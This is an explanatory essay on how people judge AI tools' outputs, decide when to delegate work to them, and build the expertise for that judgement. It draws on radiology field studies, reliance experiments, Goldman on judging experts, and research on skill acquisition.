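# Judging when AI tools are right, wrong or appropriate, and whether people can keep that judgement when they work with AI

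## What does it mean to judge an AI tool right, wrong or appropriate?

Doctors, lawyers, programmers and many other workers now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems, computer programs that learn from large amounts of data to produce diagnoses, drafts, forecasts or code. These systems make mistakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the machine can do the work but the worker remains responsible for the result, as is still the case in most of these jobs. Workers must now decide whether to hand a task to the system and whether to believe its output. Their employers must decide whether to allow the system in the workplace at all.

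### Output, task and deployment judgement

When a hospital's software for reading chest X-rays marks a faint shadow in the left lung as a possible tumour, a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, must decide whether the mark is correct. Her decision is an output judgement, a verdict on a single answer or action of an AI system.

Task judgement is deciding whether the software should read this sort of film, and how closely she should check its readings. She might let it sort healthy job applicants' routine films but read every film of a former cancer patient herself. Deployment judgement is deciding whether the hospital should use the software for chest X-rays at all. That decision usually falls to people who look at error rates, prices and legal duties, and who may never see a scan.

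Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. A hospital can be right to install software that is wrong about a particular patient. A radiologist can catch every false mark the software makes and still lose time, because she would have read the films faster without it.

### Why a right answer can be inappropriate

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) describes two ways to grade the radiologist's decision. Outcome-graded reliance counts it as appropriate if she accepted a correct mark or rejected a wrong one. Strategy-graded reliance, which Fok prefers, asks whether she had reason to expect the AI to do better than she would. If she has been right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, she should follow the AI when she is unsure, even if it turns out to be wrong. Outcome grading can't help someone who is deciding now, because the result isn't in yet. It can also give opposite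 grades to the same decision. A bank officer who follows the same advice on two identical loan applications has acted appropriately on one and inappropriately on the other if one borrower repays and the other defaults.

By the same standard, an inaccurate tool can be appropriate if its answers are easy to check. Fok imagines an AI system that names the right image category only 10% of the time, but gives explanations that let people tell at once whether it is right. Avery, who scores 80% alone, accepts the answers that check out and works out the rest herself, which raises her score to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. Blake improves from 50% to 55% in the same way. Maze solutions are somewhat like this, because following a drawn path is much quicker than finding one, although a path that runs through a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit. X-ray answers are mostly harder to check, because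 even when software highlights the patch of lung behind its answer, the radiologist still has to work out what the patch is.

A correct answer can still be inappropriate to rely on if nobody can account for it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat delegation as assigning authority and responsibility as well as work. Suppose the radiologist signs the software's report unread and the report is correct. A surgeon then asks how she ruled out an old scar, and she cannot tell him. If the software is far more accurate than she is, Fok's standard might excuse the signature, but being able to answer for a decision is a separate requirement that accuracy alone does not meet.

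The word "right" barely applies to some questions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a 2026 paper on how people choose among AI advisors, deals with personal and moral advice, where there may be no single correct answer to compare the output with. People must still decide whether it is appropriate to ask a machine for such advice.

### The delegation rule

Delegating a task to an AI is appropriate when the AI's expected loss plus the cost of checking its work is lower than the person's expected loss plus the cost of their time. Expected loss is the chance of a wrong result multiplied by the loss it would cause. The comparison is more complicated in Huang and colleagues' model, because checking catches only some errors and the person then has to redo those cases.

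Let *p* be the person's chance of being right and *a* the AI's. Let *d* be the share of AI errors that checking catches, *C* the cost of checking, *T* the cost of doing the task by hand, and *L* what a wrong result costs compared with a right one. Delegation then pays when

(1 − *a*)(1 − *dp*)*L* + *C* + (1 − *a*)*dT* < (1 − *p*)*L* + *T*

The left side includes the errors that checking misses, the checking itself and the redone work. Several of the task features that Tomašev and colleagues list fit into this formula. A critical task has a large *L*, a reversible one has a smaller *L* because someone can undo the damage, and an easily verifiable one has a low *C* and a high *d*.

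Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician from Collab-CXR, a dataset in which 33 clinicians diagnosed chest X-ray cases with and without AI. They used a strict standard, counting a reading as right only if it matched expert labels on all 14 possible findings. Working alone, the clinician was right in 17 of 38 cases and the AI in 14. With the AI's output, the clinician was right in 15, and average time per case fell from 172.5 seconds to 116.8. They infer from these figures that the clinician spent about 107 seconds per case on checking and caught roughly 9% of the AI's errors.

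If *L*, the loss from an error, is measured in the clinician's own time, reading with the AI beats reading alone only when *L* is less than about 18 minutes. At those values, accepting the AI's answer unchecked is better still, and it beats reading alone until *L* reaches about 36 minutes. Above that, the clinician should work alone. On these numbers, a quicker look with the AI's answer in view is never the best of the three options. But the result rests on only 38 cases, and two more correct readings with the AI would overturn it. Huang and colleagues offer the exercise as a way of connecting data to the model, and do not claim that it tests the model.

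The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. In the model's default numbers, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which counts each unit of the worker's effort as only 0.3 units of its own. Suppose a task takes 2.5 units of effort and the worker is too poor at checking the AI's output for checking to be worthwhile. Delegating saves her 2.5 units and loses her 0.1 × 14, or 1.4, so she delegates. The institution loses 0.1 × 26, or 2.6, and gains only 0.3 × 2.5, or 0.75. Her task judgement is sensible given her own gains and losses, but a hospital that based its deployment judgement on the software's accuracy alone would not have foreseen the problem.

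### Experience, tacit knowledge and trust

A radiologist relies largely on experience-based judgement, because she has no table of *p*, *a* and *d* for the film in front of her. Experience-based judgement is the ability to see what a case calls for, developed through many past cases and their outcomes. Rules express only part of it. Much of the rest is tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words.

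The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." His first example was a cyclist who keeps her balance without knowing how, and another was medical diagnosis. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but Polanyi held that this knowledge is useless until the student has learnt to apply it at the bedside. He compared recognising a disease to recognising a face. The British police of his day kept a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the picture served only as one clue among others.

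Polanyi's explanation is that a skilled person relies on the details while attending to the whole. If she turns her attention to the details, she can no longer perform well. So a radiologist may see that a marked shadow does not look like a tumour but be unable to list the details she relied on, and a checklist written from her account would omit part of her skill. Later study can still identify some of what is missing, as studies of movement do for the muscular acts in a skill.

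None of this makes the expert's feeling of certainty reliable. Polanyi cites experiments in which people learned to anticipate an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables, but named the wrong syllables when asked which ones they were. An expert's explanation of how she checks an AI system is therefore weak evidence of how she does it, so we have to assess the quality of her judgement from her decisions.

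Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whereas reliance is the behaviour of acting on that party's advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experimental studies and argue for keeping the two apart. Someone may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or trust it highly because it tends to agree with them. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor measure of judgement. Two radiologists may be equally good, or equally bad, at spotting their software's errors even if one trusts it far more than the other.

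### How experiments score reliance

Researchers mostly observe judgement in behaviour using a set-up from research on human advice. The participant gives a first answer, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme with four outcomes for questions with a right answer.

| First answer | AI advice | What the person does | Outcome |
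|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes it | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changes it | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the answer | Under-reliance |

Two ratios summarise the table. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the first two rows in which the person kept her right answer. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the last two rows in which she followed the AI's correct advice. A person who judges the advice perfectly scores 1 on both. Appropriate reliance means scoring high on both, because a person can score 1 on the first by never changing her answer, or on the second by always following the advice.

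The table leaves out cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because they can't show whether someone relied on the advice. If the radiologist sees no tumour, the software finds none and she signs, her report would read the same whether she weighed the advice, followed it blindly or never looked at it. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies nevertheless used an older scoring method that uses only the advice and the final answer. This method counts a shared right answer as appropriate reliance and a shared wrong one as over-reliance, even if the participant never saw the advice.

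Simpler measures have a different weakness, because they record how far people follow an AI's advice but not whether that advice was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer, which leaves out the uninformative cases where the two already agreed. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the AI's.

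In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI system that combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the specifications. The experimenters set the system to be right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed. When participants could see that the assessments agreed, they followed the advice more but were no better at telling good advice from bad.

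This set-up makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice, whereas in a hospital the software's mark may already be on the screen when the radiologist opens the image. Answering first may well change how she treats the advice, so reliance rates from such experiments may not apply to her daily work.

### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose the radiologist and the software each give a yes-or-no reading of 100 films. Both are right in 70, only she is right in 10, only the software is right in 15, and both are wrong in 5. She scores 80 alone and the software scores 85. Someone who always picked the correct reading when the two disagreed would score 95, missing only the 5 films that both got wrong.

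Everything depends on the 25 films on which they disagree.

| How she settles the 25 disagreements | Right picks (average) | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own reading | 10 | 80 |
| Tosses a coin | 12.5 | 82.5 |
| Follows the software in 15, chosen at random | 13 | 83 |
| Always follows the software | 15 | 85 |
| Always picks the right side | 25 | 95 |

To beat the software alone, she must pick the right side in more than 15 of the 25 cases (60%). The two then achieve complementarity, a joint result better than either gets alone. Someone who decides by coin toss does better than she would unaided, but worse than the software alone.

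*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) supplies the theory behind such a table. Its baseline is the score of whichever does better alone, the radiologist or the software, here 85. Its benchmark is the best score a perfectly rational chooser could expect from the information available. That equals 95 only if something in each case reveals who is right, so in practice the benchmark is probably lower. The paper divides the shortfall from this benchmark into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. If 95 is attainable, the radiologist who always follows the software loses 10 points, all from relying on it too much. The one who follows it in a random 15 relies on it exactly the right amount, but loses 12 points because she cannot tell the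 cases apart.

The split also explains how someone can rely on the software too much and yet score higher by relying on it completely. Suppose she follows the software in 12 of the 15 films where it alone is right, and in 8 of the 10 where she alone is right, and scores 84. Most of her mistakes are over-reliance, yet she would score 85 if she always followed the software. Telling her to trust it more or less would not solve the problem, which is that she can hardly tell its good readings from its bad ones.

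So far every error has counted equally. Suppose instead that the 10 films on which only she is right show tumours that the software missed, and the 15 on which only the software is right are false alarms of hers. If she can't tell the two groups apart, following the software means 10 missed tumours, and keeping her own readings means 15 needless follow-up scans. She should keep her own readings if a missed tumour is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm, even though the software is more accurate.

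## What kinds of expertise does this judgement need?

The radiologist in the 100-film example lost points because she could hardly tell the software's good readings from its bad ones. To do better, she would need to know about lungs and their diseases, how this software fails, the particular patient and hospital, and her own weaknesses. Knowing the software's limits and her own helps her decide whether to delegate a film, and knowing about lungs, the patient and the hospital helps her catch the software's errors when she checks its work.

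### Four kinds of knowledge

Domain knowledge is the most obvious requirement. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophy paper on how laypeople can choose between specialists, defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022), a study of 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital, describes a doctor using this kind of knowledge. Software had marked two spots on a chest scan as possible nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The doctor recognised them as normal bone protruding into the picture, while someone without his training would have had only the software's marks to rely on.

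Sound domain knowledge can also stop fitting the work. In *Ontological deskilling*, Germenis (2026) argues that this is happening in precision medicine, which groups patients by molecular differences and predicted risk. A doctor may still recognise a disease but never have learnt the categories hospitals now use to divide its patients for treatment.

Knowing how the tool fails is separate from knowing the field, because AI systems do some hard tasks well and some easier-looking ones badly. A doctor's sense of which cases are difficult doesn't reliably predict where the software will go wrong. The hospital's breast radiologists had learnt that their software marked harmless scars and stable calcium deposits, so they could dismiss those false alarms quickly instead of checking every mark with equal care. But they came to dismiss most marks after a brief look, and without full feedback on patients'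 later health, nobody could tell whether that habit was safe.

Local knowledge covers facts about the case that never reach the tool. One breast radiologist recommended a biopsy (removing tissue for testing) of an area that looked fairly harmless, because the patient had just learnt that she had a raised genetic risk. Software that receives only the image would miss the genetic risk. Offices have unwritten facts too. Ruthanne Huising, whose research is cited in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026), found that official workflows depend in practice on workarounds and informal negotiation. An AI system that has only the written procedure may propose a change that breaks one of these informal arrangements.

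Knowing one's own limits protects against under-reliance. A chest radiologist who said "I know my limitations" thought the software was worth the extra time because it made nodules stand out. But self-doubt is of little use by itself. A children's radiologist who kept disagreeing with her software wondered whether she was the one who couldn't read the images, and had no way of finding out.

### Must one be able to do the work?

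All four kinds of knowledge are easier to acquire by doing the work, but Rousse, a philosopher, and Scapini, who works at an AI company, think someone who can't do the work can still judge it. They argue that expertise is turning into "orchestration expertise", the ability to direct AI systems, assess what they produce and take responsibility for it, even when the person could not have produced it. They describe three stages in which people acquire this expertise.

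Their main case is Maya, an accountant with fifteen years' experience at a restaurant chain. Her managers gave her three months to build a live revenue report in Power BI, a program for interactive charts. She had never used it and could not program. At first she pasted in code from the chatbot ChatGPT, and nothing worked. She made progress when she began asking ChatGPT to explain the steps and comparing its results with her own Excel reports and the company's accounting system. She caught the mistake when the code returned figures for the whole fiscal year instead of the days she had asked for. She could not learn from ChatGPT what her company's database required, so she got help from a financial controller in Mexico City she had met in a WhatsApp group, who showed her how he structured his data.

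Maya could not write the code, but she already knew how to work out the kind of figures it was meant to produce, and she could check its results against her accounts. Her case shows that people can judge the result of work they cannot do when they have another way of knowing what the result should be.

Maya's checks don't show that she could judge the code itself. If the code counted sales twice whenever a restaurant changed its name, her figures would match the accounts until the first such change. If it also let every employee open confidential records, comparing figures would never reveal the problem. A programmer might find both faults by reading the code. Maya would also lose part of what she checks against if the company stopped producing the Excel reports because Power BI had replaced them.

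This is also a single anonymised consulting case. One of the paper's two authors led the engagement, and they do not say how many errors Maya caught or missed. Their other example, a song that an eight-year-old made in an afternoon with AI tools, offers less support. They argue that she learnt to tell whether the lyrics expressed what she wanted to say, but only she could judge that. They do not claim that she could judge the music as a composer would.

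Rousse and Scapini's position is narrower than it first appears, because they require the orchestrator to have deep experience of the field. On their account, Maya needs to know accounting but not programming.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), call the ability to do a job contributory expertise. Interactional expertise falls between that and knowing nothing about the job. Someone who has it speaks the language of the work fluently but cannot do the work. Collins acquired it by spending years among physicists who search for gravitational waves. He could discuss their experiments but could not have run one.

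Their distinction supports the idea that people can judge work they can't do, but only if they have interactional expertise, which comes from long conversation with people who do the work. Reading about the work is not enough. Maya had contributory expertise in accounting. She had little of either kind in programming, and relied on people in her WhatsApp group for some of it.

A chatbot is also harder to judge by its language than a person is. Someone who talks fluently about a trade has usually spent a long time among people who practise it, so their fluency is some evidence of knowledge. A chatbot produces fluent trade language whether its answer is right or wrong, so a manager who knows only how good work sounds can't tell its good work from its bad work.

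### When experts cannot judge the tool

Lebovitz and colleagues studied radiologists who all had contributory expertise, yet most had trouble using the AI. The researchers spent more than 500 hours over ten months observing three departments. In each department, radiologists formed an opinion before looking at the software's result, which usually differed from theirs and came without an explanation.

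| Department | What the radiologists could check against | Usual response to a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Detailed CT scans (X-ray slices through the body), adjustable contrast, earlier scans | Examined the marked spot again and regularly changed the diagnosis |
| Breast cancer | Breast X-rays, earlier images and health records, with under three minutes per patient | Glanced at the mark and dismissed it |
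| Bone age in children | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images | Looked at both again and rarely changed the answer |

Only the lung department consistently took the software's results into account. When the software marked three spots that a radiologist there had not flagged, he examined each one, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. The researchers call such checks interrogation practices, meaning ways of relating the software's results to what the doctor already knows.

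The bone-age radiologists had no comparable way to investigate. They estimate how mature a child's skeleton is by matching an X-ray of the hand to standard images spaced one year apart, whereas the software gave answers such as 11 years 8 months. In published tests, the software had agreed with radiologists on whether a child's bone age was normal in over 95% of cases. In daily use, its estimate roughly matched the radiologist's in only about a third of cases. Both figures can be true, because two readers can differ by a year and still agree that a child is within the normal range, but the 95% figure is of little use to a radiologist who has to report an age.

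All three departments viewed new technology favourably, so attitudes do not explain the difference. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three factors, which are how far the software reduced the doctors' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much their other equipment let them investigate. Three departments are too few to separate these factors. Still, the lung radiologists, like Maya, had further evidence to consult. The bone-age radiologist could only look again at the X-ray she had already read, so she had no other evidence to settle a disagreement with the software.

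The study can't show that the lung department made better diagnoses, because the researchers did not have patients' long-term outcomes. The breast radiologists may have been right to ignore most of the marks.

### Can a layperson judge a machine as she judges an expert?

If domain experts find this hard, people outside the field need some other way to decide. Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree when she cannot assess the question herself. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of bias, and past track records. He had human experts in mind, and some of these sources provide much weaker evidence when the expert is a machine.

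Arguments are the weakest of them. Goldman accepts that a novice usually can't assess an expert's premises, but thinks she can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not. He adds that quick, smooth replies may be a sign of mastery, but a weak one, because a well-coached witness can give them too. They are no sign of mastery in a chatbot, which answers everything quickly and smoothly. The hospital's imaging tools offered no arguments to assess. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that medical AI should let doctors see how it reaches its recommendations, so that they can engage with them critically. That would help doctors more than patients, who would still be unable to assess most of the reasons.

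Agreement counts only if the advisers are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that a thousand of them add nothing to his word. He shows why with probabilities. Suppose adviser X is right 80% of the time, whether the claim in question is true or false. When X endorses a claim, the listener should multiply its odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the odds were even, the claim is now 80% likely. When adviser Y endorses it too, she should multiply the odds again, by

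P(Y endorses it | X endorses it and it is true) / P(Y endorses it | X endorses it and it is false)

If Y is equally reliable and makes errors independently of X, this ratio is also 4, and the claim becomes about 94% likely. If Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, the ratio is 1 and the claim stays at 80%.

Two chatbots trained on much the same text may share many errors, so their agreement can be much weaker evidence than it seems. Asking one chatbot twice helps only if it repeats right answers more reliably than wrong ones, and can't reveal an error it makes every time. The same reasoning supports the hospital's rule that radiologists form an opinion before they see the software's result. A chest radiologist who finds no nodules gains some evidence that she is right when she learns that the software found none either. She would gain less if she had seen its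 result first.

Credentials are much less useful for judging AI systems than for judging people, because AI systems' abilities are uneven. A person who has passed the radiology exams can almost certainly do the easier tasks that the exams left out. An AI system may not be able to, so a regulator's approval or a high test score is good evidence only for the kind of task it was tested on.

Evidence of bias is still useful, but the seller is the person to examine for it. Goldman cites a 1999 study which found that 38% of non-profit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Levina, Lebovitz and Lifshitz-Assaf similarly warn leaders against relying on the performance figures in sales materials.

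Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Few people can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anyone in the right place can see whether the prediction was correct. A novice can therefore confirm that someone has expertise she lacks. Goldman concedes that novices can seldom get these records. A juror, for example, cannot look up how often an expert witness has been right. Machines are easier to test, because a hospital can run software on thousands of old scans.

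The test is useful only if the hospital will use the same version of the software on similar patients, and deciding which patients count as similar takes domain knowledge. The test also needs unmistakable outcomes, but in much professional work the only available "outcome" is another expert's opinion.

### Can the accuracy figures be trusted?

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) followed 23 managers at the same hospital for 11 months as they considered five AI tools. Most of the managers also worked as radiologists, so they had domain knowledge when judging whether to deploy the tools. All five tools had high reported accuracy but performed poorly when the hospital tried them.

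The managers traced the problem to the labels behind the accuracy figures. Developers train and test such a tool on cases that experts have already labelled, and treat those labels, called ground truth, as the right answers. They often summarise the results as the area under the curve, or AUC. The developers of one lung cancer model reported an AUC of 0.944, which means the model would score a randomly chosen scan labelled as cancer above a randomly chosen scan labelled as clear about 94% of the time. AUC measures agreement with the labels, so a high figure can be misleading if the labels are wrong.

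Some labels are much more reliable than others. A biopsy can support a breast cancer label, but there is no such test for bone age. Radiologists use different reference books, and the same radiologist may read the same X-ray differently on another day. A high score for a bone-age tool means that its readings agree with those of whoever labelled its test cases, and a hospital whose doctors use another book could reasonably find it wrong.

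Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish the know-what in a label from the know-how behind it. A label records an expert's verdict but not how she dealt with her uncertainty, for example by comparing old images or ordering another test. Much of this know-how is what Polanyi called tacit knowledge. A manager deciding whether to buy a tool should therefore ask who labelled the cases and how anyone could know the labels were right. Asking this takes no domain knowledge, but the manager may need a radiologist to interpret the answer.

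Both field studies come from the same well-resourced hospital in 2019, so they are less independent than studies of two hospitals would be. The particular failures were specific to the tools of that time, but labels remain a problem wherever experts disagree about the right answer.

### Is answering for the result part of the expertise?

Rousse and Scapini include responsibility in expertise itself. On their view, someone who delivers software promises that it will work as agreed, that she will repair it if it doesn't, and that she will make amends if the failure is her fault. People can be better or worse at listening to clients, keeping commitments and restoring trust, so Rousse and Scapini count these skills as part of being an expert. Goldman's definition, by contrast, includes only true beliefs and the skill to apply them.

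Expertise and responsibility don't always belong to the same person. A retired radiologist may judge a friend's scan very well but have no duty to the hospital, while a hospital director may have to answer for a diagnostic tool without being able to read a single image. It is therefore clearer to treat responsibility as a duty separate from expertise.

The duty does affect how people use their expertise. One chest radiologist said she knew of no colleague who looked less closely because of AI, since "at the end of the day, you're still responsible." A bone-age radiologist worried that she would have no answer if someone asked how she knew a child's bone age was 11 years 8 months. Both had a reason to check the AI's output because they would have to answer for the result.

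A person's expertise limits what they can honestly promise. Maya can vouch for the revenue figures because she can compare them with the accounts and explain any difference. She isn't a programmer, so she can't promise that the code won't expose confidential records. Her company needs someone else to answer for that part of the work.

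## How is the judgement acquired, and how long does it take?

Maya caught ChatGPT's mistakes because she had spent fifteen years doing restaurant accounts, but long experience doesn't always produce good judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They expected to disagree, because Klein had spent much of his career studying experts who decide well under pressure, and Kahneman had spent much of his showing how intuition goes wrong. Instead, they agreed that intuition becomes skilled only under two conditions. The work has to be regular enough that signs a person could notice are reliably linked to certain outcomes, and the person needs plenty of practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs.

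### When experience turns into skill

Klein studied the commanders of fire crews, who have no time to draw up and compare plans. Commanders usually thought of only one option, although Klein and his colleagues had expected them to narrow the choice to two. A commander recognises the fire as a familiar kind, and a plausible action comes to mind. He imagines carrying it out in that building. He does it if it would work, adjusts it if it has a flaw, and moves on to the next most plausible action if he can't easily fix the flaw. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. It draws on patterns the commanders had built up over more than ten years of real and imagined fires.

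A radiologist may work in much the same way when her software marks a shadow. She thinks it looks like an old scar, tests that idea against last year's scan, and tries another if it doesn't fit.

This works for fire commanders because burning buildings probably give signs before they collapse. Share prices give no such signs, since any public information that predicted a price would already have changed it. So Kahneman and Klein would trust an experienced commander's hunch about a building over an experienced trader's hunch about a share. Work can be uncertain and still have patterns that people can learn. Good poker players lose many hands, but good bets win often enough for players to learn to recognise them.

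People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he gave them the disease and his predictions appeared to be correct.

People can't tell from their own confidence whether they have learnt anything. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure that he could foresee how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were close to worthless, but he still felt certain. People can also be skilled at some tasks in their field and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. An auditor who is good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse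 at spotting signs of fraud. By the same reasoning, a radiologist could have had excellent conditions for learning to read chest films and poor conditions for learning to judge software that reads them.

Other researchers accept most of this. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise develops only under specifiable conditions. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* adds that the learner must be motivated enough to practise in a structured way. Researchers agree much less about what that practice must involve.

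### What kind of practice, and would AI take it away?

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described skill as developing through five stages, with a sixth that few people reach. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, restate the stages with examples from driving, chess and cooking. A novice cook follows the recipe. An advanced beginner has learnt to notice things no recipe can define, such as the smell of olive oil starting to burn. A competent cook plans the whole meal and regrets it if the pasta goes cold. A proficient cook sees at once that a sauce is too thin but has to think about how to thicken it, while an expert sees the problem and deals with it immediately. Masters, at the sixth stage, experiment with new ways of working.

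Rousse and Dreyfus think that people get beyond competence only if they care how things turn out, enjoying their successes and brooding on their failures. If so, an AI system that takes over routine work could do trainees a lot of harm, because routine cases are where intuition typically forms. Approving the system's drafts would be a poor substitute for doing the work, because a trainee would never choose a plan or feel that the result was hers.

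The psychologist Fernand Gobet explains expertise by what experts store in memory. In *Three Views on Expertise* (2017), he describes how a chess player comes to see a familiar group of pieces as a single unit, or chunk. A chunk that often recurs with variations can grow into a template, which has a fixed core and slots for the details that vary. With practice, the player links these patterns to actions, such as putting a rook on an open line.

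In Gobet's theory, forming a new chunk takes about 8 seconds, and adding something to it takes 2 more. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. At 8 seconds each, forming 100,000 chunks would take only about 220 hours, whereas the usual estimate for becoming a master is 10,000 hours. Players must therefore spend most of their time on something else, presumably encountering the patterns and finding out which moves work in them.

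Shortcuts may therefore be possible. Gobet thinks that teachers can break a skill into small parts, order them from simple to complex, vary the examples, and leave real-life situations until later. On this view, trainees could lose their routine work without much harm if they got enough exercises instead. A trainee radiologist, for example, might study thousands of old films with known outcomes. The Dreyfuses would object that a skill can't be divided like this, and that people learn it only by facing real tasks.

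Anders Ericsson, another psychologist, attributed outstanding performance to deliberate practice, effortful training on particular weaknesses, guided by feedback. Repeating familiar work does not count. If he is right, handing routine films to software could even help a trainee who spent the time saved on difficult films with a teacher. She would gain nothing if the hospital used that time to see more patients.

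All three theories are older than today's AI systems, so these predictions are inferences, and trials in which beginners learn with AI are a better test of them. The theories also overlap more than their supporters sometimes suggest. For example, Rousse and Scapini argue that even an expert in the Dreyfus model has to return to effortful practice to keep learning.

Skill in one field rarely carries over to another, according to reviews of training in chess, music and working memory. Gobet finds that he, the Dreyfuses and two philosophers who think experts follow conscious rules all expect this, though their views of expertise otherwise differ. Someone who has become good at judging the accounts an AI system prepares may therefore not be able to judge the contracts it drafts.

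### Do experts think ahead?

Gobet (2018), in *The Future of Expertise*, criticised the Dreyfus account. He took the Dreyfus brothers to claim that experts act purely on intuition, without analysing or searching through possibilities. He objected that this ignored Adriaan de Groot's research, first published in 1946, in which chess players were asked to think aloud. That research and later studies showed that strong players looked ahead a great deal when they needed to.

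Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) called this a caricature in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*. The Dreyfus brothers had written that experts do without problem-solving only "when things are proceeding normally", and their book has a section on how experts deliberate when they are unsure. Stuart Dreyfus had also discussed de Groot in a 1982 paper. He argued that calculation can't be crucial to a master's skill, because strong masters still play at expert level with ten seconds a move. He added that looking ahead suits chess unusually well, since a future position is as complete and clear as the present one. People in other work may look ahead much less.

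Gobet (2018), in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, answered that de Groot's players also searched in ordinary positions, including one that reminded several of them of openings they knew. On unusual positions, he quoted the Dreyfus brothers' book, which says that deliberation doesn't require calculation but then describes players who calculate. Rousse and Dreyfus's later chapter distinguishes an expert's "perspectival deliberation" from the calculation of less skilled people, but de Groot's players calculated even though they were experts.

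Gobet has the stronger argument about chess. Fast play shows how much a master can do by recognition alone, but think-aloud records show that masters with more time use it to reason through the position.

The dispute matters less for AI than one might expect, because Rousse and Scapini think that checking AI output calls for reflective judgement and falls outside the normal flow in which an expert simply acts. Both sides could then accept that a person learning to check an AI system needs to practise reasoning about its answers as well as see many of them.

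Reasoning can also fail, because people may stay fixed on their first idea without noticing. Gobet describes a study in which chess experts found a familiar solution to a position and then said they were looking for a better one. Eye tracking showed that they kept returning to the squares that mattered for the first solution. A radiologist who has seen the software's mark may likewise believe she is examining the whole lung afresh while her attention keeps returning to the mark.

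### Is an AI tool regular enough to learn?

A person learning to judge an AI tool has to find out which signs accompany its mistakes. She can't start from her own sense of what is difficult, because the tool's abilities are uneven.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (*Organization Science*, 2026), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants who had it completed about 12% more of the work, finished about 25% faster, and produced better answers. The researchers also chose a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, in which a spreadsheet seemed to give the answer but interview notes pointed to a different one. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve this problem than those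 without it.

This result comes from an old model, and a current one might solve the problem easily. The tool was also new to most of the consultants, so the result doesn't show whether they could have learnt its limits with time. The more lasting point is that nothing in the problem showed them that they shouldn't use the AI for it.

A tool's abilities can be uneven without being irregular, however. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, yet people easily know when to use it. The researchers showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to branching arrangements of seven. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams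 or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for each diagram it got right.

Average bids fell from 27 cents among people who had seen one failure to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to lower bids more, but bids averaged 23 cents after easy failures and 25 after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. So people didn't seem to penalise the tool more for failing on diagrams that humans find easy. The pattern of failures was about as easy to spot as it could be in this experiment, because participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty. Average bids also don't measure whether anyone learnt which diagrams to keep away from the tool.

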